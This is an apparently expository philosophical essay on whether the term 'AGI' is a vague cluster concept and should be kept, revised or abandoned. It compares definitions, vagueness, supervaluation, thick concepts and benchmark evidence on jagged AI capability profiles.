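# AGI as a vague cluster concept: whether to keep, revise or abandon the term

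## What "AGI" means and the three options for the term

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can handle many different kinds of problems, as a person can. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, such as a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else. Most people who use the term also have some level of ability in mind, commonly that of an adult human, but they agree on little else. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes a field with no accepted definition. Two people who know exactly what a system can do may still disagree over whether it is an AGI, because they mean different things by the term. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was close, Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* noted that by some older definitions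 it had arrived years before, while by others AI systems still lacked essential abilities.

People can keep the term "AGI" as a loose label, revise it by giving it a better definition, or abandon it.

### Where the term came from

The researchers who founded AI in the 1950s and 1960s mostly wanted to build machines with something like human general intelligence. By the 1990s, most of the field had turned to single tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, came to represent that work. Some researchers thought their colleagues had lost sight of the original goal. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the popularity of "AGI" to their frustration.

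*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) contains the first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". The paper is about arms races, and in particular what would happen if states could automate all military production. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that would equal or exceed the brain in speed and complexity, could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could serve wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. The examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an airplane, analyzing intelligence data and planning a battle. Such systems would not have to be designed like the brain or be conscious.

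The people who made the term popular did not know of this paper. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The existing phrase "strong AI" was unsuitable because its opposite, "weak AI", sounded like an insult to other people's systems, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for John Searle's thesis about whether a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. "General intelligence" also recalled the *g* factor, the statistical quantity psychologists use to summarize the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do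 well on others.

Goertzel was never wholly happy with the name and found fault with each of its three words: no real system is completely general, nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence is, and "artificial" suggests a mere tool. The dates are slightly uncertain. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, dates the coinage to 2001 and the book to 2007, but Goertzel dates the book to 2005.

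The book's definition already differed from Gubrud's. As Burnell and colleagues quote it, an AGI has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solves complex problems in many contexts, and learns to solve problems that were unknown when it was built. Gubrud's definition required only the competence needed for the job. A system with no understanding of itself would therefore have met the 1997 definition but not the later one if it matched the brain in speed and complexity and could use general knowledge to fill almost any industrial or military role.

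A conference series that began in 2006 spread the term through a small research community. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time but outside that community, told Scientific American that the term was pejorative because it divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time on narrow problems, although much of the narrow work later proved useful. Companies then adopted the term, and in 2018 OpenAI included it in its Charter, a statement of the company's principles. According to Mitchell, common definitions dropped physical skills once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, and AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, or when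 they are asking whether a machine is conscious. In 2026, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* reported that the principles OpenAI published that April give AGI less weight than the Charter did.

### Five current definitions

Five definitions show the range of what "AGI" now means. The first is in OpenAI's mission statement, in its Charter, and the other four are from people who study or measure intelligence. *Position: Levels of AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind, compared nine earlier definitions and proposed a graded scale. Chollet (2019), who created the ARC puzzle test, defined intelligence itself, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* turns that definition into one of AGI. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), borrows from psychometrics, the science of mental testing. The last definition is from Goertzel (2023), in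 *Generative AI vs. AGI*.

| Source | An AGI is a system that… | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | is highly autonomous and outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Results in work that has a market value |
| Morris and colleagues | performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Breadth and level of performance on non-physical tasks |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | matches the learning efficiency of humans | How much prior knowledge and experience a new skill requires |
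| Hendrycks and colleagues | matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | A profile of scores across ten mental abilities |
| Goertzel | achieves varied goals in varied contexts, including ones its creators did not anticipate | Adaptation and transfer to unfamiliar situations |

OpenAI's definition has an obvious measure, economic value, but Morris and colleagues point out that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no well-defined price. They also object that a system might be able to do valuable work but never be used for it, for legal or social reasons. Their own definition therefore concerns what a system can do, whether or not anyone deploys it. It leaves out physical tasks and includes the ability to learn new tasks. It compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill, so only fluent, literate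 speakers of English set the standard for writing English. "Competent AGI", the level in the table, is one of several levels from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". In DeepMind's later framework, Burnell and colleagues would instead test machines against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.

Chollet argues for measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it already knew, how much practice it had and how different the new task is from earlier ones. He considers performance the wrong measure because a developer with unlimited training data can, as ARC Prize puts it, "buy" skill at almost any task. The result then reflects the data more than the system's ability to cope with something new. Chollet treats generality as a matter of degree and does not claim that his definition is the only correct one.

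Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. They weight ten abilities equally at 10% each, including reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory storage, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. They describe their target as human-level AI rather than "economy-level AI" and don't claim to predict automation.

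Unlike the other four, Goertzel does not define AGI by comparison with people. Goertzel would be willing to call a machine an AGI if it adapted well to unforeseen situations, even if it fell short of human ability in many respects. A separate term, "human-capable AGI", covers systems that can also do everything people can do with their intelligence.

Two hypothetical machines show how much definitions of AGI can disagree. The first does most paid work better than people do, without supervision, but retains nothing from one week to the next. It is an AGI under OpenAI's definition but not under the psychometric one, because a zero for memory storage limits its total score to 90%. The second learns unfamiliar skills as quickly as a bright person but has not been taught any law, medicine or history. It meets ARC Prize's definition but would be of little use to an employer.

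Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that better measurement alone will not remove such differences. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes behavior and evaluates it, as "health" does. Defining AGI by paid work, or leaving out bodily skill, is partly a decision about which abilities are worth having or building.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and what a definition can change

Philosophers distinguish between ambiguity and vagueness, two defects that people confuse in ordinary speech. A word is ambiguous when it has several meanings, each of which may be precise. For example, "bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that holds money. A word is vague when it has borderline cases that no further fact about the thing would settle. You can count every hair on a man's head and still not know whether to call him bald.

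"AGI" is both ambiguous and vague. It is ambiguous because OpenAI and ARC Prize, for example, use it for different properties, and each of those uses is vague. OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid, and it is not obvious that 51% of any of these would be enough. Legg and Goertzel's early description of AGI was a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. Morris and colleagues observe that this leaves open which tasks and which people. A speaker can remove the ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend, but that meaning will still be vague until somebody draws a line. Each admissible way of drawing the line is called a precisification.

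Some disputes about AGI involve neither defect. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were already AGIs because they could do things they had not been directly trained to do. Goertzel replied to claims of this kind that such models have a very wide scope, but one limited to the tasks in their training text. Both sides care about generality, and they disagree in large part about how far the models go beyond their training, which researchers can investigate with experiments.

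It also helps to distinguish the word "AGI" from the concept and the thing. The concept is roughly the condition that a speaker thinks a system must meet to qualify. The thing is the system itself, if any exists. People can use different words for nearly the same concept, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil did when he said "strong AI" for nearly what Goertzel called AGI. They also use "AGI" for several concepts, as the table shows. Redefining the word doesn't change the machines, so GPT-5 would have had the same trouble with memory whatever anyone called it. Doubting that the thing exists is also different from objecting to the word. The psychologist Alison Gopnik does both in Scientific American, where she says that there is no such thing as general intelligence, natural or artificial, and that "AGI" is little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

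### Conceptual engineering and the three options

Conceptual engineering is the practice of assessing how well a concept serves its purpose and then keeping, changing or dropping it. In their introduction to *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020), Herman Cappelen and David Plunkett stress that a concept can fail by leading people into bad reasoning, supporting an injustice, holding back a science or being incoherent. They add that finding a better concept is only part of the work, since somebody must also persuade other speakers to adopt it.

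The standard example is the philosopher Sally Haslanger's account of gender and race, from a 2000 article on what gender and race are and what we want them to be. Haslanger wanted a concept of "woman" that would help in understanding and fighting injustice, rather than a report of what people ordinarily mean by the word. In this account, a woman is someone whom others systematically subordinate, economically, politically, legally or socially, because of real or imagined bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction. Similarly, a group is racialized when its members are subordinated or privileged because of bodily features that people take as signs of ancestry in a particular region. A female head of state whom nobody subordinates would not be a woman in this sense. Critics take that as proof that Haslanger has changed the subject. Haslanger accepts that some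 females would not count, because the purpose of the concept is to pick out a pattern of oppression. The example is standard because it clearly shows the central dispute, which is whether a concept's usefulness for a purpose can justify departing from what people already mean.

Burgess and colleagues' volume lists four responses to a defective concept: live with it, improve it, replace it for certain purposes, or abandon it. For "AGI" these reduce to three, because replacing a term and abandoning it both mean no longer using it, whether or not another term takes its place.

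Keeping the term means continuing to use it as an umbrella for related projects and systems, and being more specific when precision matters. Goertzel defends this approach by comparing it to biology, where researchers study viruses even though "life" has no crisp definition.

Revising the term means keeping the word but giving it a stricter meaning, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with their percentage score. They complain that the criteria for AGI keep shifting as machines improve, and they intend a fixed list of abilities to stop that.

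Those who would abandon the term could replace it with a narrower one. The technology executive Mustafa Suleyman has proposed "artificial capable intelligence" for systems that can carry out complex, many-step tasks in the open world. His test is whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within months. The article in Scientific American speculates that a drier name, such as "advanced complex information processing", might have made people less likely to see machines as human or to fear an apocalypse.

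Which option is best may depend on what people want the word for. The researchers who adopted it in the 2000s needed only a loose name that set their work apart from narrow systems such as chess programs. Someone who wants to measure progress needs a list of tasks and a human comparison group. OpenAI promises in its Charter that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which nobody can estimate without knowing what would count as success. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that it would be impossible to write a regulation to fit every definition of AGI. A person could consistently keep the word as the name of a research field, accept a revised definition for a benchmark, and refuse to sign a contract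 that contains it.

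## How a cluster concept works, and whether AGI is one

Keeping "AGI" as a loose umbrella term makes sense only if a word can be useful without a strict definition. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that many ordinary words are. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he asks what makes board games, card games, ball games and ring-a-ring-a-roses all games. Many games have winners and losers, but ring-a-ring-a-roses does not. Chess takes skill, some dice games are pure luck, and patience has no opponent. Wittgenstein found no feature common to every game, only overlapping similarities, which he called family resemblances. In a family, two sisters may have the same nose, while one of them walks like a cousin whose nose is different. He accepted that people can draw a sharp boundary around "game" for a special purpose, but thought they could already use the word without one.

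Resemblance alone is too easy to find, since even a pocket calculator resembles a mathematician in one respect. Later philosophers used a more definite model, the cluster concept, which applies to a thing when enough of a set of features is present, with no single feature required. The model can take the form of a sum. Give each feature a weight *w*, score the thing on each feature *f* from 0 to 1, and apply the word if

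*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ ≥ *t*

where the weights add up to 1 and *t* is the threshold. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, two longtime commentators on AI, proposed a test with almost exactly this form. It consists of ten very different tasks. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), they treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Each task in effect has a weight of one tenth, the threshold is 0.8, and a system can fail any two tasks and still pass.

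### Threshold, weights and features

People who agree that AGI is a cluster concept can still disagree about a particular system. They may, for example, put the threshold in different places, which is the same kind of vagueness as in "bald". If Marcus and Brundage had required only seven tasks, some systems that now fail would pass.

They may also weight the features differently. Suppose one system scores 90 for reasoning and 30 for learning, and another has the scores reversed. If reasoning has two thirds of the weight, the first system totals 70 and the second 50. If learning has two thirds, the totals are reversed. With a threshold of 60, which system counts as an AGI depends on the weights.

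Finally, they may disagree about which features belong on the list, such as motor skill, independent goals or consciousness. Leaving a feature out is mathematically the same as giving it a weight of zero, but the disagreement is different in kind. Two people who weight memory differently are still talking about the same thing, but if one person's list covers only paid work and the other's covers only learning, the problem is probably ambiguity.

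The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how much the choice of tests matters. In the score tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model beats its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every capability test with a result for both. Some margins are wide, such as 41.4% against 18.1% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. But Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave both models 61 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. That was five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On Artificial Analysis' index for coding agents, Astra was two points ahead of Sol. These results can all be right because they are based on different tests.

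### Testing a claim on every admissible definition

Supervaluation is a way to reason with a word whose boundaries nobody has settled. Kit Fine applied it to vague language in 1975. You evaluate a claim under every precisification of the word, meaning every way of making its boundaries exact. The claim is determinately true if it is true on all of them, determinately false if it is false on all of them, and indeterminate otherwise. A man with no hair is bald wherever you draw the line, so it is determinately true that he is bald. If a man with thinning hair is bald on some ways of drawing the line and not on others, it is indeterminate whether he is bald.

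The table applies four possible meanings of "generally intelligent" to a calculator, a person and Astra. It uses that term rather than "AGI" because a person is not artificial.

| "Generally intelligent" means… | Pocket calculator | Typical adult | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| converses and solves problems in many fields about as well as a person | No | Yes | Yes |
| masters unfamiliar, game-like environments in about as few actions as a person | No | Yes | Yes, on 96% of levels |
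| retains what it learns from one week to the next | No | Yes | Depends on whether stored notes count |
| does most kinds of freelance work as well as a paid professional | No | No | No, about 21% of projects |

The 96% comes from ARC-AGI-3, an interactive test from ARC Prize that gives no written instructions, so a system has to work out the goal. ARC Prize cautions that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. The entry on memory is based on a feature that lets Astra keep notes during long coding sessions and search earlier parts of its work. The 21% comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives results for several companies' models on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects.

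The calculator fails on every meaning, so it is determinately not generally intelligent. Astra passes on some and fails on others, so its status is indeterminate. A typical adult fails the last test, because hardly anyone could work professionally as an architect, an animator, a composer and a data analyst. Individual people also fail the definition in OpenAI's Charter, because no individual outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Anyone who is certain that people have general intelligence must therefore reject both the test and the definition as ways of making "general intelligence" precise. They could still be acceptable meanings of "AGI", which applies only to machines. If AGI has to be the kind of intelligence that individual people have, the last row is irrelevant and whether Astra qualifies depends largely on what counts as memory. If AGI is the ability to replace a workforce,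 the last row matters most.

Some claims are true even when the main question has no answer. If a new model equals or beats Astra on every feature, then it is generally intelligent if Astra is, however we make the term precise. But one rival model rarely equals or beats another on every feature. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 97.6% to 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and trails it by 57.2% to 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on how much weight each test gets.

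Critics of supervaluation point out that it also makes some odd claims true. "There is an exact score at which a system becomes generally intelligent" is true on every precisification because each sets an exact score, even though no particular score is the right one. Someone must also decide which precisifications are admissible. This is a minor problem for "bald", where people disagree over a few hundred hairs, but a serious one for "AGI", where they disagree over whether a system needs a body.

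### The argument from clear cases

Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego (2026) think the missing boundary does not matter much. In their Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they argue that current language models already have general intelligence. They use a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. The philosophy news site Daily Nous quoted much of their argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. They accept that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", but say that we recognize paradigm cases, meaning clear and typical examples, without one. Humans are a paradigm case of general intelligence. A pocket calculator clearly lacks it, although it is better at arithmetic than any human.

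They then remove requirements that they think people impose only on machines. Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the university, lists four: perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking, and abilities beyond those of humans. No individual person is perfect or can do everything, so it would be unfair to require either of a machine. The remaining requirements are breadth, or ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance within those areas.

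Chen and colleagues rely on behavior as evidence, because that is how we judge other people. They sort it into three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they do not require because few humans achieve it. They say the leading models meet the first two levels, and conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

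The argument succeeds against anyone who says that "general intelligence" means nothing without a precise boundary. But agreeing that a human has it and a calculator doesn't is not enough to settle whether a language model does. A language model resembles a human in conversation and a calculator in other respects, such as having no body and doing nothing until somebody asks. Anyone who places it nearer the human has to specify which similarities matter, as the list of breadth, depth and unnecessary requirements does. That list is one reasonable precisification, but it needs to be defended against the others.

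In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig likened language models to ENIAC, the American computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could follow loops and conditional instructions. But generality has an exact meaning in computing. Alan Turing described a universal machine as one that can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, given the right instructions. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous, doubts that Turing would have applied the same idea to intelligence. Easwaran also points out that Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence and set aside the view that nothing does. That assumption makes humans their main paradigm case of general intelligence.

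Another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, objects to judging intelligence by behavior alone. In principle, an enormous table could list a suitable reply to every possible conversation. A machine that looked up its replies in the table would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on the answers. When a person answers well, we also know that a human brain produced the answer without help from a phone. We know that a computer works differently, and taking that into account is not bias. Maudlin compares this to shopping for fruit, where a quick glance is normally enough unless you know that people have been filling the shops with convincing fakes.

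If Maudlin is right, general intelligence is not a pure cluster concept, because it requires the right kind of inner process, however well a system does on the other features. But the table looks like an increasingly poor description of current models. OpenAI says that Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, when the best previous bound was 240. Nobody could have stored that proof in advance, because nobody knew it. Maudlin could still be right about the concept, since a process can produce new results and be unlike human thought. But given this result, people who deny that Astra is intelligent need to say what its process lacks, other than a resemblance to human thought.

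Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, objects that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent. They define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, but they reject the objection that some of those tasks require a body. They call it an anthropocentric bias, because people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it answered questions by radio. Story answers that the alien may well be intelligent but lacks general intelligence as they first defined it, since humans control their movements and the alien does not. Chen and colleagues could be defended on the grounds that moving a hand is not a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows a few exceptions. Either defense changes or interprets the list of features, so it needs its own argument. Will Conner, another commenter, similarly complains that the alien example is about intelligence, while the conclusion is about general intelligence.

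The blog post *Turing cycles* goes further and rejects the question. It describes human-level intelligence as a "tangle of related things", so AI has it in one sense and not in another. This is close to what supervaluation implies about Astra. The post also objects to moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI", because "AGI" brings to mind Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. A reader who accepts the modest claim that chatbots are broadly capable may then come to believe a much larger one.

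### Intelligence as a thick concept

Story's objection leaves open why anyone should put motor control on the list or leave it off. Experiments can show whether a machine can tie a shoelace, but not whether that ability is part of intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who call intelligence a thick concept, think such choices depend partly on values.

The philosopher Bernard Williams made the idea of thick concepts well known in the 1980s. A thick word both describes and evaluates, whereas a thin word such as "good" or "wrong" evaluates but describes very little, and a word such as "rectangular" only describes. When you call a man cruel, you say that he willingly makes others suffer, and you condemn him for it. "Intelligent" works in a similar way. It describes how someone reasons, learns or solves problems, and it is usually a compliment.

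Philosophers disagree over whether the description in a thick concept can be separated from the evaluation. If it can, researchers could measure what "intelligent" describes without the praise it carries. John McDowell argued that the two cannot be separated in thick concepts generally. On his view, somebody who did not understand why people value kindness, for example, could memorize a list of kind acts but would not know which other acts belong on it. If the same is true of intelligence, psychologists cannot define it with a neutral list of abilities.

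The disagreement over learning speed is an example. Chen and colleagues say that needing far more data than a child does not count against language models, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good a player as one who took a single year. Chollet, by contrast, defines intelligence by learning efficiency. They could agree on how much data a model used and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, because Chen and colleagues value what a system can do and Chollet values how efficiently it learned. Chen and colleagues make a similar choice when they reject speed, efficiency and profitability as standards for general intelligence because, they say, these reflect what companies want.

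Mikhail Belkin, one of the four, says the topic is "emotionally charged" because it threatens our belief that humans are uniquely intelligent. That reaction is easier to understand if the word is partly a compliment, since people weren't generally upset when calculators became better than them at long division.

Thick concepts can be measured usefully. "Healthy" is a thick word too, and doctors can still measure blood pressure. Values affect which measurements people take and how much each one counts, but once those choices are made, whether a system reaches a certain score is a matter of fact. Someone who publishes an AGI score can deal with the influence of values fairly well by listing the abilities measured, giving their weights and explaining both choices.

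### What keeps the features together

A list of features may be useful without corresponding to anything in nature. You could make a cluster concept out of being red, being expensive and having been made on a Tuesday. It would have clear and borderline cases like any other, but you couldn't infer anything about the third feature from knowing that a thing had the other two. Scientists want their categories to support such inferences.

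The philosopher Richard Boyd tried to explain why some clusters support generalizations from observed cases to new ones and others don't. His explanation relies on homeostatic property clusters, which are sets of properties that occur together because causal mechanisms keep them together. "Homeostatic" comes from biology, where it describes processes that hold a body steady, such as temperature control. Species are the usual example of such a cluster. Members of a species share many traits because of common ancestry and interbreeding, although any one animal may lack some of them and the species' boundaries may be fuzzy. A concept of this kind can be vague and still be scientifically respectable.

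Matthew Slater proposed a less demanding version in a 2015 article, *Natural Kindness*. He drops the requirement for a mechanism and requires only that the cluster be stable, meaning that the presence of some of the properties makes the others likely across the conditions that matter to the people using the category. Slater's version is easier to apply to AI, because researchers can check whether abilities occur together without knowing why. Leon Bergen, a linguist who co-wrote the Nature comment, says that we still lack a detailed account of how language models acquired their abilities.

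Human abilities do occur together, a pattern that psychologists summarize with the *g* factor. The pattern might reflect a single property of the brain, or different tests might draw on overlapping sets of simpler processes. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that it would also appear if abilities helped one another grow, as when a good memory makes it easier to learn words and knowing more words makes things easier to remember. Only this last explanation closely resembles Boyd's homeostasis.

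Davide Serpico doubts that even human intelligence is a natural category. In *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?* (2018), he argues that the standard view treats general intelligence as a hidden essence and does not match how the mind is organized. He considers Boyd's account as a better alternative, but finds problems with that too and concludes that there is no need to treat intelligence as a kind. If he is right, asking whether a machine has reached "general intelligence" means comparing it with something that may not exist as a single thing even in humans.

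### Reynolds's account of AGI

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, takes the more optimistic view that general intelligence is a homeostatic property cluster and that tests for AGI should treat it as one. He objects that the test battery by Hendrycks and colleagues weights all abilities equally, when some are more central than others. He argues that a slow system can still learn, but one that cannot store anything new is "missing something constitutive". He also objects that the battery measures each ability only once, so it cannot distinguish a lasting ability from one that disappears when conditions change.

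Reynolds replaces the equal weights with weights based on two sources. The first is how strongly each ability correlates with *g* in humans. The second is a judgment about which abilities depend on others, for example that nobody can build up knowledge without memory. An ability's weight is *w* = λ*g* + (1 − λ)*s*, where *g* and *s* are its shares under the first and second sources, and λ, the weight on the human data, is between 0.6 and 0.9. Reynolds gives an illustrative set of weights and, elsewhere in the paper, an example profile for a model that reasons well but has a poor memory. He does not multiply the two together, but the calculation is simple.

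| Ability | Score | Reynolds's weight | Points at 10% each | Points at Reynolds's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85 | 14% | 8.5 | 11.90 |
| Knowledge | 80 | 13% | 8.0 | 10.40 |
| Mathematics | 70 | 13% | 7.0 | 9.10 |
| Reading and writing | 75 | 12% | 7.5 | 9.00 |
| Working memory | 72 | 12% | 7.2 | 8.64 |
| Visual processing | 68 | 8% | 6.8 | 5.44 |
| Auditory processing | 60 | 8% | 6.0 | 4.80 |
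| Long-term storage | 45 | 7% | 4.5 | 3.15 |
| Long-term retrieval | 50 | 7% | 5.0 | 3.50 |
| Speed | 90 | 6% | 9.0 | 5.40 |
| **Total** | | | **69.5** | **71.3** |

Reynolds's weights raise the score of a model with a bad memory. The biggest reason is that long-term storage, its worst ability, counts for 7% instead of 10%. The extra weight on reasoning and the lower weight on retrieval also raise the score, while the lower weight on speed, the model's best ability, partly offsets these gains. These weights are hard to reconcile with his complaint about missing memory. A system that stored nothing could score at most 90 under equal weights, but 93 under his. He also gives hearing slightly more weight than storage, although he elsewhere calls hearing peripheral and storage central.

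Reynolds could reply that storage and retrieval are two halves of one ability in the psychological theory he uses, and that their combined weight is 14%, the same as that of reasoning. Under equal weights, however, their combined weight is 20%.

The trouble probably comes from the human data. Correlations with *g* come from differences between people, and almost everyone can form new memories, so we can learn little from these correlations about a mind that cannot. Similarly, having a heart explains none of the differences between runners' times, because every runner has one. Reynolds describes his weights as a starting point that other researchers might reasonably change. By his own rule, equal weighting did no real harm if the two totals differ by less than five points, and here they differ by 1.8.

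The paper's stability measures account for memory much better than its weights do. Reynolds proposes three measures, each scored between 0 and 1. The first compares a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses before and after a change in conditions, such as the loss of a search tool. The second is the share of newly taught material the system retains after one, three and seven days, tested in fresh sessions without notes. The third is how steadily it corrects its mistakes over several attempts. He multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so one low score sharply reduces the combined score. A system with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets about 0.55, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary average. Under his suggested rules for regulators, a system with no lasting memory could not reach the higher categories, whatever its total on the ten abilities.

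Reynolds has not tested any of this on a real system, and the paper's scores are all illustrative. He does make predictions that would count against his account if they failed. One is that models that retain little of what they learn will become much worse at new reasoning problems after a 72-hour delay, even if they initially did as well as models that retain more. This prediction seems likely to fail for a language model whose internal settings do not change between sessions, because it starts each new session in the same state and a three-day delay should not affect its reasoning. A person with severe amnesia may also reason well. If so, memory and reasoning are less tightly connected than his account requires, at least over a few days.

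Reynolds also distinguishes tools that extend an ability from tools that hide its absence. A system that scores 80% at finding information with its database and 65% without it has an ability of its own, but one that drops to 20% was relying on the tool. This distinction can be hard to apply, as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. AGI Society reports a score of 99.9% when the software around the model preserved its reasoning between steps, but 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software. By Reynolds's rule of thumb, a fall of more than 30 points suggests that the ability belonged to the tool. But the software was preserving the model's own reasoning. A person who forgot every thought between moves would also do badly, and nobody would conclude that their short-term memory had been hiding a lack of ability.

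### Jagged profiles and a single scale

AI systems are quite jagged, meaning that a single system's ability is very uneven across tasks. People's abilities are more closely correlated, so someone who is brilliant at one thing is rarely hopeless at another. In an extreme example of jaggedness, Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 but roughly 21% on the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI's tables contain other low scores, such as 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a test in the company's science and health category.

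A low percentage score may only mean that the test was hard. The Remote Labor Index is more informative than most tests because it compares the AI's work with a human's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each project is a real commission, such as redesigning an engagement ring or animating an advertisement, and human evaluators judge whether the AI's version is at least as good as the one a paid professional delivered. A freelancer therefore completed every project on which Astra failed, while very few people could solve the mathematics problems on which it succeeded.

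Even this comparison is a little unfair to Astra, because the projects come from many different trades and any one freelancer would fail most of them too. A low total may show only that a system is not a whole team of specialists. The pattern of successes and failures is better evidence. The Center for AI Safety compared models' success rates with the time each project had taken a human. If the same things were difficult for people and machines, success rates should have fallen as projects got longer, but they stayed level or rose slightly. The models couldn't do some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours.

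The gaps can close quickly. When the index came out in October 2025, the best result was 2.5%. Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Jaggedness may therefore be a stage of development rather than a permanent difference from people, though we can't tell from the index which abilities will catch up next.

Other evidence suggests that AI abilities are closely related. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) places many models and tests on one scale. It gives each model a single number for capability and each test two numbers, one for difficulty and one for how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model's expected score on a test depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty, so researchers can compare models that never took the same tests. The method would be of little use if a model's score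 on one test didn't help predict its scores on others.

This resembles the *g* factor in people, and *Defining Intelligence* proposes to understand AGI in the same way, as the shared variance in AI systems' performance, or the extent to which their scores on different tasks rise and fall together. But shared variance is a property of a group of models, so it cannot show whether any one of them is about equally good at different tasks. Suppose three models score 60%, 80% and 98% in mathematics and 2%, 8% and 21% on freelance work. A single scale ranks them perfectly, because the model that is better at one is also better at the other, but all three are far better at mathematics than at freelance work. A single scale is therefore compatible with jagged profiles, and AI research has found both.

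The likely reason is that developers who use more computing power, more data and better training methods tend to raise many scores at once, which has little to do with homeostasis. This gives AI abilities something like Slater's stability from one generation of models to the next, but it does not keep the abilities of any one model in balance. Developers can train a model intensively on code without making it any better at listening to music. In people, the abilities that everyday life requires develop together, so an employer who hires a mathematician can safely assume that she will remember last week's meeting.

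*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against the "linear model of intelligence", which assumes that all intelligent beings fall somewhere on a line from less to more intelligent. Excellent results on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, are not enough to conclude that a system has broad abilities beyond it. Epoch AI, a research group that ranks models on a single capabilities index, found a similar limit when it gave six models real tasks from its own work (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

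## Life, species and health in sciences without an agreed definition

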